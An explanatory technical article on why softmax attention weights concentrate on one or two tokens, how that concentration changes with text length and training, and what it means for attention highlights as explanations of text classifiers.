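# Why softmax attention concentrates on one or two tokens, and what that does to attention-based explanations

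## What does an attention highlight show?

Attention is a component of neural networks that process text. It gives each token (a word or a piece of one) a weight, and the network bases its output on an average in which tokens with larger weights count more. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so they look like shares of importance, and developers often show them to readers. An attention highlight colours each word by its attention weight. *TransICD* (2021) describes a system that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries, and it includes a highlight in which the words "urinary tract infection" stand out for that disease's code. In many trained models, most of the colour falls on one or two words, which can be as broad as "age" or "drugs".

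Attention came into wide use through machine translation. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as a single fixed-length vector (a list of numbers), and they did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word and computed a new set of weights over those vectors for every word of the translation. They also plotted the weights as a grid of grey squares, in which anyone who knows both languages can check the alignments, such as French "zone" with English "Area".

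A classifier offers no such check, because its output is a single label. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) still applied the practice to classification in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. They coloured the words of restaurant reviews by weight and argued that attention gives insight into which words contribute to the decision. Others made similar claims for medical text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) later disputed these claims, and *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the large literature that followed.

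### One sentence through a classifier

Suppose a model with a single attention layer on top of an encoder has to decide whether the note "rash began after new drugs" reports an adverse drug reaction. Jain and Wallace mostly studied models with this design. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) call it the typical model in the debate.

The model first looks up a vector for each token. These vectors are fixed after training and don't depend on context, so "drugs" starts with the same vector here as it would in a police report.

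The encoder then mixes in context. It is commonly a recurrent network that reads the sentence once from left to right and once from right to left, then joins the two results at each position. This gives one encoder state per token, written hᵢ for the token at position i. The state at "drugs" also carries information from "rash" and "new", because the network read those words too. Bahdanau and colleagues intended each state to summarise the words before and after it, with the emphasis on those nearby. A highlight colours the words, but the attention weights apply to these states. A dark "drugs" therefore means that the vector at that position received a large weight, and part of what that vector holds may have come from "rash".

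Next, a small trained function gives each state a score, a single number that can be positive or negative. A usual form is

eᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

where the matrix W and the vectors v and b are the same for every document. Yang and colleagues liken their version of v to a fixed query, "what is the informative word". In the ordinary set-up nobody marks the words that ought to score high. The training data consist of notes and labels, and training moves the scores towards whatever values reduce the errors on the labels.

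Softmax turns the scores into attention weights αᵢ. The model multiplies each state hᵢ by its weight and adds up the results to get c = Σ αᵢhᵢ. A final layer then uses only c, not the original words, to compute the probability that the note reports a reaction.

### Softmax and temperature

The softmax formula, with a temperature T, is

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Plain softmax has T = 1. Dividing one weight by another cancels the denominator and leaves

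αᵢ / αⱼ = exp((eᵢ − eⱼ) / T)

so the score gap between two tokens, together with the temperature, fixes the ratio of their weights. The absolute size of the scores is irrelevant: adding 100 to all of them changes nothing. Here is the example sentence with invented scores.

| Token | Score | Weight at T = 1 | Weight at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rash | 2 | 0.111 | 0.198 |
| began | 0 | 0.015 | 0.073 |
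| after | 0 | 0.015 | 0.073 |
| new | 1 | 0.041 | 0.120 |
| drugs | 4 | 0.818 | 0.537 |

The score for "drugs" is 2 higher than the score for "rash". At T = 1, that makes its weight exp(2), or about 7.4, times as large. At T = 2 the factor is exp(1), or about 2.7, and at T = 0.5 it would be about 55, with "drugs" holding 98% of the total. Softmax turns differences in score into ratios of weight, so a moderate lead in score can look like near-total dominance in a highlight. No token's weight is exactly zero, though, and even "began" has a weight of 1.5%. Extra tokens would reduce the shares of both "drugs" and "rash" but wouldn't change the ratio between them, provided the two scores stay the same.

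Turning weights into colours takes another decision, and practice varies. Yang and colleagues, whose model weights sentences as well as words, multiplied each word's weight by the square root of its sentence's weight so that important words in unimportant sentences would stay visible. *Progress Notes Classification and Keyword Extraction using Attention-based Deep Learning Models* (2019) uses a percentile cut-off to turn the weights on clinical notes into a list of keywords, and keeps a whole word if any of its pieces passes. As Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro point out in *From outputs to insights* (2024), a display that picks out words instead of shading them needs some rule of this kind. One option is to keep the k tokens with the largest weights. For the example sentence, k = 1 gives only "drugs", which tells a clinician very little, while k = 2 gives "rash" and "drugs", which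 conveys most of the sentence's meaning.

### What changes in a transformer

The classifier above produces one row of weights per text, while a transformer, the design behind current language models, produces many. A transformer stacks attention in layers, and each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Within a head, every position has its own row of weights over the positions it can attend to. BERT-base, a transformer that researchers often use for classification, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of n tokens yields 144 × n rows.

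Producing a single highlight means reducing the attention weights from many layers and heads to one set, and there is no agreed way to do it. The simplest method is to average the heads in the last layer. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) considers this alongside a dozen other explanation methods, several of which combine attention with other signals using hand-made rules, and notes that each method makes its own assumptions. Mihaila instead trains a small network to combine 24 attention values per token, largely using words that people or another language model have marked as important. Choosing one good head doesn't seem to work well either. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that preliminary tests on BERT-like models gave "little hope" of finding a single layer or head whose weights look convincing. *The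 Map of Misbelief* (2025), which is about detecting false statements by language models, tries several ways of combining tokens and heads.

Attention highlights are hard to interpret partly because context is mixed in every layer, whereas the simple classifier mixes it only once. By the upper layers, a position holds information from much of the text, so we can learn little from a weight on that position about the word originally there. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link. It averages the weights across heads, adds an equal share for the shortcut that carries each position's own vector forward, and multiplies the resulting tables layer by layer. Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes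 how much could flow between an upper position and each input word.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" tested rollout and flow, two methods of combining attention weights across layers, on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To measure each word's importance, the researchers replaced it with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The choice of method therefore made a large difference on that task, even with the same model and sentences. It made hardly any difference on a sentiment classifier, where the weights were compared with a gradient measure (how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's vector). The last-layer correlations there were 0.09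 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all close to useless.

Attention weights, however they are combined, also can't fully show how much a token contributes to the output, because each weight multiplies a vector whose length and direction affect the sum too. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) therefore measure a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the relative length of its vector, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the layer's output. In heads they plotted from the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token received a large share of the attention but contributed very little to the output. In the one-layer classifier too, a large weight on a short vector can affect the output less than a modest weight on a long one.

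### Faithful or merely plausible

A highlight can be judged on plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, or on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, because the good ones come with more convincing highlights, yet the colours would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

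A real evaluation found a milder version of this. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) built a model that assigns medical codes to hospital notes, with a separate set of attention weights for each code. For 100 predicted codes, a physician read short snippets without knowing which method had chosen them, and selected those that adequately explained the code. The physician selected the attention snippet for 46 codes and the snippet from a word-matching method for 48. The word-matching method compared the note with the official description of the code and never consulted the model. It had an advantage, as the team acknowledged, because they left out cases in which it found no match (about 12% of note–code pairs in the test set). With one physician and 100 codes, a difference of two is also too small to be meaningful. Still,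 the physician accepted the word-matching snippets about as often as the attention snippets, even though they could agree with the model's computation only by coincidence.

An expert's approval of a highlight is thus evidence that it is plausible, but does not show that it is faithful. *TransICD* concludes from sensible-looking highlights that the model's reasoning correlates closely with the features a human coder would look for, which the highlights alone cannot establish. A highlight can also be faithful but implausible. If a classifier had learned to recognise adverse reactions by the letterhead of one specialist clinic, a highlight on the letterhead would seem absurd to any doctor, yet it would correctly show what the classifier had used. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. If people already understood how the model worked, they would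 not need the explanation.

### Measuring concentration

The claim that most of the weight sits on one or two words is about concentration, which can be measured in several ways. The table applies these measures to the example sentence's weights at T = 1 and includes the two extremes for comparison.

| Measure | Formula | Example | All five tokens equal | One token holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
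| Largest weight | max αᵢ | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Share of the top two | sum of the two largest αᵢ | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Entropy | −Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ | 0.66 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Effective number of tokens | exp(entropy) | 1.94 | 5 | 1 |
| Herfindahl index | Σ αᵢ² | 0.68 | 0.20 | 1 |

Entropy measures how spread out the attention weights are, and its exponential, the effective number of tokens, is easier to interpret. An effective number of 1.94 means that the weights are about as spread out as an even split between two tokens. The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, sums the squares of the weights, so it depends mostly on the largest one.

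The measures can disagree, especially on long texts. If one token holds 0.82 of the weight and a single other token holds the remaining 0.18, the effective number is 1.6. If 400 tokens share that 0.18 equally instead, the effective number rises to 4.7, but the largest weight stays the same and the Herfindahl index falls only from 0.70 to 0.67.

In transformers, measured concentration also depends on whether attention is averaged before or after computing the entropy. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) averages the heads of a layer first and then computes the entropy. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026), which studies image models, computes the entropy of each row within a head and then averages. Averaging first can hide concentration in every head. For example, if one head puts all its weight on "rash" and another puts all of it on "drugs",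 each has an effective number of 1, but their average has an effective number of 2.

Both works also divide the entropy by ln n, its maximum for n tokens, to get a number between 0 and 1. This helps compare texts of different lengths, but it can mislead. Attention split evenly between two tokens scores 0.43 in a text of five tokens and 0.10 in a text of a thousand, even though two tokens hold all the weight in both.

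## Does softmax become more peaked as a sentence gets longer?

No, a longer text gives flatter weights if the scores stay in the same range, because the softmax denominator grows. If the denominator is Z, the sum of exp(eⱼ / T) over all the tokens, then adding a token with score s raises it to Z + exp(s / T). The old numerators don't change, so every old weight is multiplied by Z / (Z + exp(s / T)), which is less than 1. The largest weight can rise only if the new token has the highest score, and in that case the rise comes from that score rather than the extra length.

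In a real model, lengthening a sentence can also change the scores of the words already there, because the encoder mixes context into every state. The arithmetic below keeps those scores fixed to separate the effect of softmax from that of the learned scores.

### One leader and many equal rivals

Suppose one token leads all the others by a score gap of 5, and the others have equal scores. At T = 1 the leader's weight in a text of n tokens is

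α = exp(5) / (exp(5) + n − 1)

where exp(5) is about 148.

| Tokens | Leader's weight | Each rival's weight | Weight on all rivals | Effective number of tokens | Gap needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.0064 | 0.06 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 0.0053 | 0.21 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.0040 | 0.40 | 12 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.0009 | 0.87 | 601 | 6.9 |

The same score lead that gives a token nearly all the attention weight in a 10-token sentence gives it about an eighth of the weight in a 1,000-token clinical note. The other tokens' scores are no higher, but there are 999 of them instead of 9, and their small weights add up.

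The last column comes from setting the leader's weight to one half, which requires exp(gap) to equal n − 1. The gap must therefore be ln(n − 1), or T × ln(n − 1) at temperature T. For the leader to hold 90% of the weight, the gap must be larger by ln 9, about 2.2. The required gap grows slowly, by only about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in length. A model can therefore offset a large increase in length with a moderate increase in its score gaps, and training tends to enlarge them.

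Repetition also limits the top token's weight. A long note may mention "drugs" three times, and the encoder may give all three mentions nearly the same score. If they tie exactly, none of them can get more than a third of the weight, however far their score is above the rest. Hayase and Karakida (2026) state the general rule in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, which is that k tokens tied for the top score get at most 1/k each at any temperature above zero. With 40 tokens and a gap of 5 between the three tied mentions and the rest, each mention would get 0.31 of the weight.

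### Why the highlight can still look precise

Highlighting words by their attention weight may not show this flattening. The top token's weight is 148 times any other token's at every length, because the ratio depends only on the score gap. If the display gives the largest weight its darkest colour and shades the other words in proportion, each of them gets 0.7% of full colour, which looks white. The reader sees one dark word on a blank background whether the text has 10 tokens or 1,000, although in the longer text 87% of the weight lies on the words that look white.

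This affects the prediction as well as the heatmap. In the thousand-token text, the top token's state gets only 13% of the weight in the average that the final layer uses. The other 87% is split into weights too small to show up as colour, but together they can still contribute substantially to the average if the states they apply to point in similar directions.

A display that keeps only the top k words behaves in much the same way, since it depends only on the order of the weights. On a fixed scale, where full colour means a weight of 1, the top token would fade from almost full colour at 10 tokens to a pale tint at 1,000. Scaling to the largest weight is practical because a fixed scale would leave many long texts almost blank, but the scaled colours don't show how concentrated the attention is. Printing the largest weight or the effective number of tokens beside the text would show this.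 The effective number would be 1.4 for the 10-token text and 601 for the 1,000-token text.

### Bounds for scores in a fixed range

Real rivals don't all have the same score, but flattening doesn't depend on that. Let every score lie between a lowest value m and a highest value M, and call the difference δ the spread. Any token's numerator is at most exp(M / T), and the denominator, a sum of n terms, is at least n × exp(m / T). Dividing one by the other, and then repeating the step with the extremes swapped, gives

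exp(−δ / T) / n ≤ αᵢ ≤ exp(δ / T) / n

If δ and T stay fixed as the text grows, both limits fall in proportion to 1/n, and every weight falls with them. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) calls this dispersion. In the example with a gap of 5, the upper limit at 1,000 tokens is 0.148, close to the leading token's actual weight of 0.129. At 10 tokens the upper limit is 14.8, which has no effect because a weight can't exceed 1. The upper limit restricts the leading token's weight only when the text has more than exp(δ / T) tokens, about 148 in this example.

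*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) proves the same 1/n behaviour for softmax and any other rule that passes each score through a smooth positive function and divides by the total. The proof assumes that the scores stay within a fixed range and that the function doesn't depend on the length of the text. A temperature that changes with length breaks the second assumption, which is why some long-context models use one. The result doesn't cover entmax, which can give a token exactly zero weight and so doesn't compute its weights from a positive function in this way.

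The first assumption always holds for the classifier with a single attention layer. The tanh in its score formula lies between −1 and 1, so no score can exceed the sum of the absolute values of the entries of the vector v in size. But if v has 100 entries of size 0.3, the scores can range from −30 to 30, and the resulting bound limits the largest attention weight only in texts of more than exp(60) tokens, a number with 27 digits. Attention must disperse as length goes to infinity, but in notes of ordinary length, how concentrated it is depends on the spread of scores that the trained model actually produces.

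The transformer's score formula multiplies a query vector (from the position that is attending) by a key vector (from the token it attends to), and doesn't itself limit the spread between scores. Veličković and colleagues derive a limit from the rest of the architecture. A vocabulary is finite, so the input vectors come from a finite set and lie in a bounded region. Each feedforward layer is continuous, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another closed, bounded region. Each attention layer takes weighted averages, which stay within the same bounds as the vectors being averaged. Queries and keys therefore stay within limits that don't depend on length, and so do the scores. They conclude that for any threshold ε above zero, every weight in every head that attends over the whole text drops below ε once the text has more than exp(δ / T) / ε tokens, where δ is the maximum spread between scores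 and T is the temperature. For a spread of 5, a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 1%, that is about 14,800 tokens. The theorem requires continuous layers and a fixed temperature above zero, and it doesn't cover heads that attend only to a local window.

They also measured spreads by feeding a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two versions of Google's language model Gemma. The average spread across heads was 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger one. A head with a spread of 5.69 that attends over 4,000 tokens can give no token more than about 7% of the weight, even if all the other tokens have the lowest possible score. But heads varied a lot, and the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.78, enough for one token to hold more than 99% of the weight. So the theorem is compatible with very peaked heads at lengths people actually use.

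### What happens beyond the training length

To observe dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a small classifier with one attention head. Each input was a set of items, each with a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten class labels. The task was to output the label of the highest-priority item, which suits attention well because one item determines the answer. They trained the model on sets of 5 to 16 items and then tested it on larger ones. On sets of 16, the weights were sharply concentrated on the correct item. As the sets doubled in size, the weights spread out towards uniform.

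| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 94.3% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

Guessing would give 10%, so the model did little better than chance at the largest size. Dispersion probably isn't the only cause. The top two priorities are also closer together in larger sets, with an average difference of about 0.06 among 16 items and 0.00006 among 16,384. Even a model that always picked the item with the highest score would make more mistakes as the differences shrank, unless it scored the items perfectly. The heat maps of the weights are therefore cleaner evidence of dispersion than the accuracies. The team saw a similar pattern in the first layer of Gemma, where the entropy of the heads rose as the team asked for the maximum of longer lists.

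Mudarisov and colleagues tested GPT-2, an older language model with 144 heads, on passages from *War and Peace* of 32 to 1,024 tokens. They measured how far the weighted sum of the N highest-weight tokens lay from the remaining tokens, and compared this with the distance expected for N randomly chosen tokens. The difference stopped being statistically detectable when N reached roughly 6% of the text, or about 60 tokens out of 1,024. This fits the idea that a head can distinguish only a small part of a long text from the rest. However, they didn't test the 1/n bound on the weights directly, and their result doesn't show how quickly the top weight falls with length.

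### When the scores vary at random

The example with equal rivals ignores that scores vary, and a longer text has more chances to include a very high one. The highest of 10 independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation 1 is about 1.5 on average. The highest of 1,000 draws is about 3.2. A longer text therefore tends to have both a higher top score and more competing tokens.

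With this much variation the competitors win. The rise from 1.5 to 3.2 makes the leader's numerator about 5.5 times as large, while the denominator becomes about 100 times as large, so the top weight falls roughly 18-fold. The outcome can be different when the scores are more spread out. For standard deviation σ and T = 1, the highest of n draws is near σ√(2 ln n), and the denominator is near n × exp(σ²/2) as long as no single token dominates it. Dividing gives a rough estimate of the largest weight:

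exp(−(√(ln n) − σ/√2)²)

For any fixed σ, this estimate goes to zero as n grows. It stops being small when σ approaches √(2 ln n), and beyond that point it no longer applies because the top-scoring token's own term makes up much of the denominator. This critical value of σ is about 2.1 for 10 tokens, 3.7 for 1,000 and 4.8 for 100,000.

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) analyses this transition in transformers before training, when the scores are random because the parameters are. It uses the Random Energy Model from statistical physics, in which a system has many possible states with random energies and can either move among many of them or freeze into a few. A softmax gives the probability of each state. In the limit of long texts, the average Herfindahl index (the sum of the squared weights) is zero when σ is below the critical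 value. Above it, the index is 1 minus the ratio of the critical σ to the actual one. If σ is twice the critical value, for instance, the index is 0.5 and a few tokens hold much of the weight.

The critical value is √(2 ln n) for tokens whose vectors have equal length and do not resemble each other. It is higher when the vectors are similar, because the tokens then have part of their score in common, and that part cancels out of the softmax. Simulations with 1,024 tokens showed the same transition, though it was less sharp than the theory predicts for infinite length.

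In that frozen state the peaks have no meaning, because the network hasn't learned anything yet and its random parameters determine which token gets the weight. When Giorlandino and Goldt trained a one-layer transformer from such a start, the entropy of its attention quickly fell to near zero, and the model learned less well than one that started with small random scores. These results concern networks at the start of training and don't establish how peaked a finished classifier's attention will be. They show that a model with no knowledge of the task can still highlight a single word.

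### Three regimes

Theorists usually ask how fast the inverse temperature, β = 1/T, must grow with the text length n for softmax weights to stay concentrated. Because β multiplies the scores, a larger β sharpens the weights.

Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, answer it for a model in which every token's key is a random point on a sphere in d dimensions. The query is a fixed point q on the same sphere, and a token's score is higher the closer its key lies to q. Softmax gives comparable weights only to tokens whose scores, before multiplication by β, differ by no more than about 1/β. On a sphere this score difference corresponds to a small cap around q with a radius of about 1/√β. The surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the expected number of keys in the cap is proportional to

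n × β^(−(d−1)/2)

This number stays constant if β grows in proportion to n^(2/(d−1)), the critical rate. If β grows more slowly, more and more keys fall inside the cap and the largest weight tends to zero. If β grows faster, the cap empties and the closest token gets all the weight in the limit. At the critical rate, a few nearby tokens share most of the weight, in proportions that vary randomly from text to text. Ordinary softmax keeps β fixed, so in this model its largest weight tends to zero as n grows.

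The simulations in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* used keys spread evenly over a sphere in five dimensions, where the critical β grows like √n. The largest weight, averaged over 100 random texts per setting, was small below the critical β and approached 1 above it. The change happened near β = 2√n, or about 63 for a text of 1,000 tokens.

### Why the critical rate differs between models

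Other theories give much slower critical rates. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find that β must grow like ln n when all pairs of tokens are about equally similar, while the Gaussian model needs only √(ln n). The three rates come from different assumptions about how close the other tokens' scores are to the highest score.

Hayase and Karakida make this precise by counting N(t), the number of tokens, including the leader, whose scores are within t of the top. The critical inverse temperature is the maximum of ln N(t) / t over all t, so a group of rivals requires a higher β if it is larger or closer to the top. In the example with one leader and equal rivals, N(t) jumps from 1 to n at t = 5, so the critical value is (ln n) / 5. That is 0.46 for 10 tokens and 1.38 for 1,000. Plain softmax has β = 1, which is well above the first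 value and below the second, consistent with the leader's weights of 0.94 and 0.13.

| Model of the scores | Rivals behind the leader as n grows | Critical β grows like |
|---|---|---|
| All rivals trail by the same fixed gap | All remain at that distance | ln n |
| Independent Gaussian scores | A few come closer, but most fall further behind | √(ln n) |
| Random keys on a sphere in d dimensions | The nearest ones come ever closer to a fixed maximum score | n^(2/(d−1)) |

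Gaussian scores have no upper limit, so as a text gets longer, the top score moves further above the typical score and most of the other tokens stop mattering. Chen and colleagues show that the gaps between the top few scores shrink like 1/√(ln n), which should make the top token harder to separate from its nearest competitors, but only a few tokens are that close. With a fixed gap, by contrast, all the other tokens stay the same distance below the top score while their number grows. On the sphere, a key that points exactly at q has the maximum possible score. The top score can't rise past that maximum, and new tokens keep filling the space just below it.

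The polynomial rate, n^(2/(d−1)), is much slower in high dimensions. Going from 10 to 1,000 tokens multiplies it by 10 in 5 dimensions but by only 1.16 in 64. However, the formula describes only texts long enough to have keys very near the query, and in 64 dimensions 1,000 random keys are all far from it. At realistic lengths the scores would look more like Gaussian draws. The rate also depends on how many dimensions the keys actually occupy. As Bruno and colleagues point out, keys that lie on a lower-dimensional surface follow the rate for that smaller dimension.

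Most of the extra words in a longer text are filler, which affects the weights less when its scores are far below the leader's. Suppose three close rivals score 1 below the leader and all the other tokens score 8 below. The leader's weight is 0.47 in a text of 40 tokens and 0.41 in a text of 1,000, where the top four tokens together still hold 86% of the weight. If the filler scored only 5 below, as in the earlier example, the leader's weight at 1,000 tokens would be 0.11. A model that gives irrelevant words very low scores can therefore keep its attention concentrated over long texts, although the weights will eventually flatten as the text grows.

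### Evidence from trained models

Hayase and Karakida applied their count to the attention scores of two language models. In Qwen-7B-Chat, at 16,384 and 32,768 tokens (its training window was 8,192), the critical β grew roughly like ln n raised to a power between 1.7 and 2.3. In a much smaller GPT model that they trained on texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the power was between 0.5 and 0.7, so neither model follows the simple ln n rule. Because the critical β rises with length in both models, softmax with a fixed temperature tends to become flatter as the text gets longer, and this happens faster in Qwen. They left out the 3% to 9% of cases in which two or more tokens tied for the top score.

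A translation experiment suggests that training can compensate for length, at least within the range of lengths it covers. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) compares ordinary attention with a version that multiplies the scores by ln n. The change made no significant difference to translation quality when the training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones. This is probably because a model learns score gaps that are large enough for the lengths in its training data but too small for longer texts.

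These measurements come from sets of numbers, language models and translation, so none of them shows how concentration changes with sentence length in a trained text classifier. A direct test would need to record the scores as well as the weights, because the same top weight at different lengths requires different gaps between scores. If all the other tokens have equal scores, a token that holds 80% of the weight must score 5.1 higher than each of them in a sentence of 40 tokens and 8.3 higher in a note of 1,000. If a classifier is equally peaked on both, its learned scores must account for the extra 3.2.

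## Why do trained models put so much weight on one or two tokens?

Training enlarges the score gaps. Softmax weights have a fixed total, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it, and a small lead early in training tends to grow, even on tasks where an even spread of weight would work as well. Transformers also concentrate weight when a head has nothing useful to contribute. The head must still assign its full weight, which usually goes to a token with little content, such as the marker at the start of the text.

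### A model small enough to solve

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) reduces attention to its last step, the weighted sum of vectors. Its value-softmax model has p tokens. Token i has a score eᵢ and a vector vᵢ, and training can change both freely. The output is c = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where the αᵢ are the softmax weights. The model is more confident in the right answer the further c extends along a fixed direction β, taken here to have length 1.

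Only two numbers per token matter for the analysis. One is the score. The other is uᵢ = vᵢ · β, which measures how far the token's vector points towards the right answer, and which we can call the token's usefulness. The weighted average ū = Σ αⱼuⱼ fixes the prediction, and the probability of the wrong answer is γ = 1 / (1 + exp(ū)). Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then changes the two numbers at these rates:

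duᵢ/dt = γ αᵢ

deᵢ/dt = γ αᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

In the first equation, a token's vector improves at a rate proportional to the token's current weight. In the second, a token's score rises if its vector is more useful than the current average and falls if it is less useful. Together they form a feedback loop in which more weight makes a vector improve faster, and a better vector gives its token more weight. Varre and colleagues compare this to the replicator equation in evolutionary theory, in which a type spreads when its fitness is above the population's average.

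The subtraction of ū comes from softmax. The weights have to sum to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. A token gains weight only when it is better than average, so one whose vector points the right way still loses weight if the average is higher.

### The early leader wins

Varre and colleagues assume that all scores start equal, so every token has weight 1/p, and that the tokens' usefulness values all differ, as they would with random starting vectors. They prove three things about what happens next.

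The order of the tokens by usefulness never changes during training. The proof tracks the product (uᵢ − uⱼ) × (exp(−eⱼ) − exp(−eᵢ)) for each pair of tokens. This product is zero at the start, because the scores are equal, and can only grow afterwards. Two tokens therefore never become equal in usefulness or score, since that would return the product to zero. The token with the most useful vector at the start has the largest weight from then on.

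The difference in usefulness between tokens i and j also grows, at the rate γ(αᵢ − αⱼ), whenever αᵢ is larger than αⱼ.

Finally, the leader's weight goes to 1 and all the other weights go to 0. If δ is the smallest starting difference in usefulness and Γ(t) is the sum of γ over training up to time t, the weight of any other token j satisfies

αⱼ / α_leader ≤ 1 / (1 + (δ / p) × Γ(t))

As the model improves, γ shrinks roughly like 1/t, so Γ(t) grows only like ln t. But it still grows without bound, so in the limit a single token gets all the weight. In a closer estimate from the same work, the other weights fall like 1/(ln t)².

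An example with two tokens shows how slow this is. Suppose both start with a score of zero and their usefulness starts at 0.5 and −0.5. The equations then give the following figures, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer.

| Leader's weight | Training time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | about 30 | 0.042 |
| 0.99 | about 42,000 | 0.00002 |
| 0.999 | about 10¹⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

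With a step size of 0.01, a time of 30 corresponds to about 3,000 steps of gradient descent, and a time of 42,000 to about 4 million. So in this example, a leader reaches 90% within an ordinary training run but wouldn't reach 99.9% in any realistic one.

When the leading token has 90% of the weight, its usefulness is 3.4 and the other token's is 0.6. The second token's vector initially pointed the wrong way, but training has reversed it. A model that split its weight equally would now also get the answer right, with a probability of 88% instead of 96%, and further training of both vectors could have brought that figure arbitrarily close to 100%. An even split would therefore have worked too, but the first token got most of the weight because the random initial vectors gave it a head start.

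If the same process operates in a real classifier, attention may highlight one word even when the text contains other usable clues. Part of that word's extra weight may come from a lead it had at the beginning of training. But real tokens differ in how well they predict the label, so which token leads early is less arbitrary in a real model than in this one.

### How far the result carries

The value-softmax model greatly simplifies real training. It gives each position in a single text its own score, whereas a classifier computes scores with one function for all documents, so raising the score of "drugs" in one note changes it in others. Gradient flow also leaves out the size and randomness of real training steps and the adaptive step sizes of common optimisers. The proof also requires the gradient to always point along β, although in the team's experiments the weights still polarised when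 it didn't.

The logarithmic rate is specific to this set-up. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) proves that, in a model that computes parity through a chain of intermediate tokens, a single gradient step puts 99% of the attention on one token with probability at least 1/4. The step changes only the key vectors. The most recent token in the chain carries the information needed for the answer, so its key gets a much larger update than the other tokens' keys. Attention can therefore concentrate very quickly when one token is clearly more useful than the others.

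How concentrated the weights become also depends on the loss function. With the logistic loss used above, the model can always become more confident, so training never quite stops. If the model is instead trained to match a target vector with squared error, γ shrinks exponentially, Γ(t) levels off at a finite value, and the weights become only partly concentrated. Varre and colleagues found more concentration in regression problems that were harder to optimise, since the error took longer to disappear. Most text classifiers use the logistic loss or its multiclass version, which produce the strongest concentration.

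### Sigmoid and linear attention

If softmax causes the competition, attention without a fixed total should show less of it. Sigmoid attention passes each score separately through 1 / (1 + exp(−eᵢ)), so one token can gain weight without another losing any. In the small model, the average ū then drops out of the score equation, and any token with a usefulness above zero gains weight. Varre and colleagues saw no comparable polarisation with sigmoid or with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Dividing by a total brings the competition back, but how strong it is depends on the function applied to the scores. Attention could still end up on one token when weights were proportional to eᵢ², which typically didn't happen when they were proportional to eᵢ.

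They then trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of random tokens. A token at the end of each sequence pointed back to an earlier one, and the model had to predict the token that had followed that earlier one. They counted a head as a sink head if it gave more than 90% of its weight to the first token at positions where the next token was random. Attention functions that divide positive weights by their total, so that they sum to 1, consistently produced more sink heads than the same functions without the division, or than linear attention, in which weights can be negative. When the training loss covered only the final prediction, and not the random positions, almost no sinks formed with any function.

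The difference also appears in large models. The team ran 1,000 text samples through two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, that otherwise had matching settings and training budgets. They measured the top token's share of the total weight in each head and found that the softmax model's heads were much more concentrated. *MHLA* (2026) reports a similar contrast for an image model, in which linear attention had significantly higher entropy than softmax.

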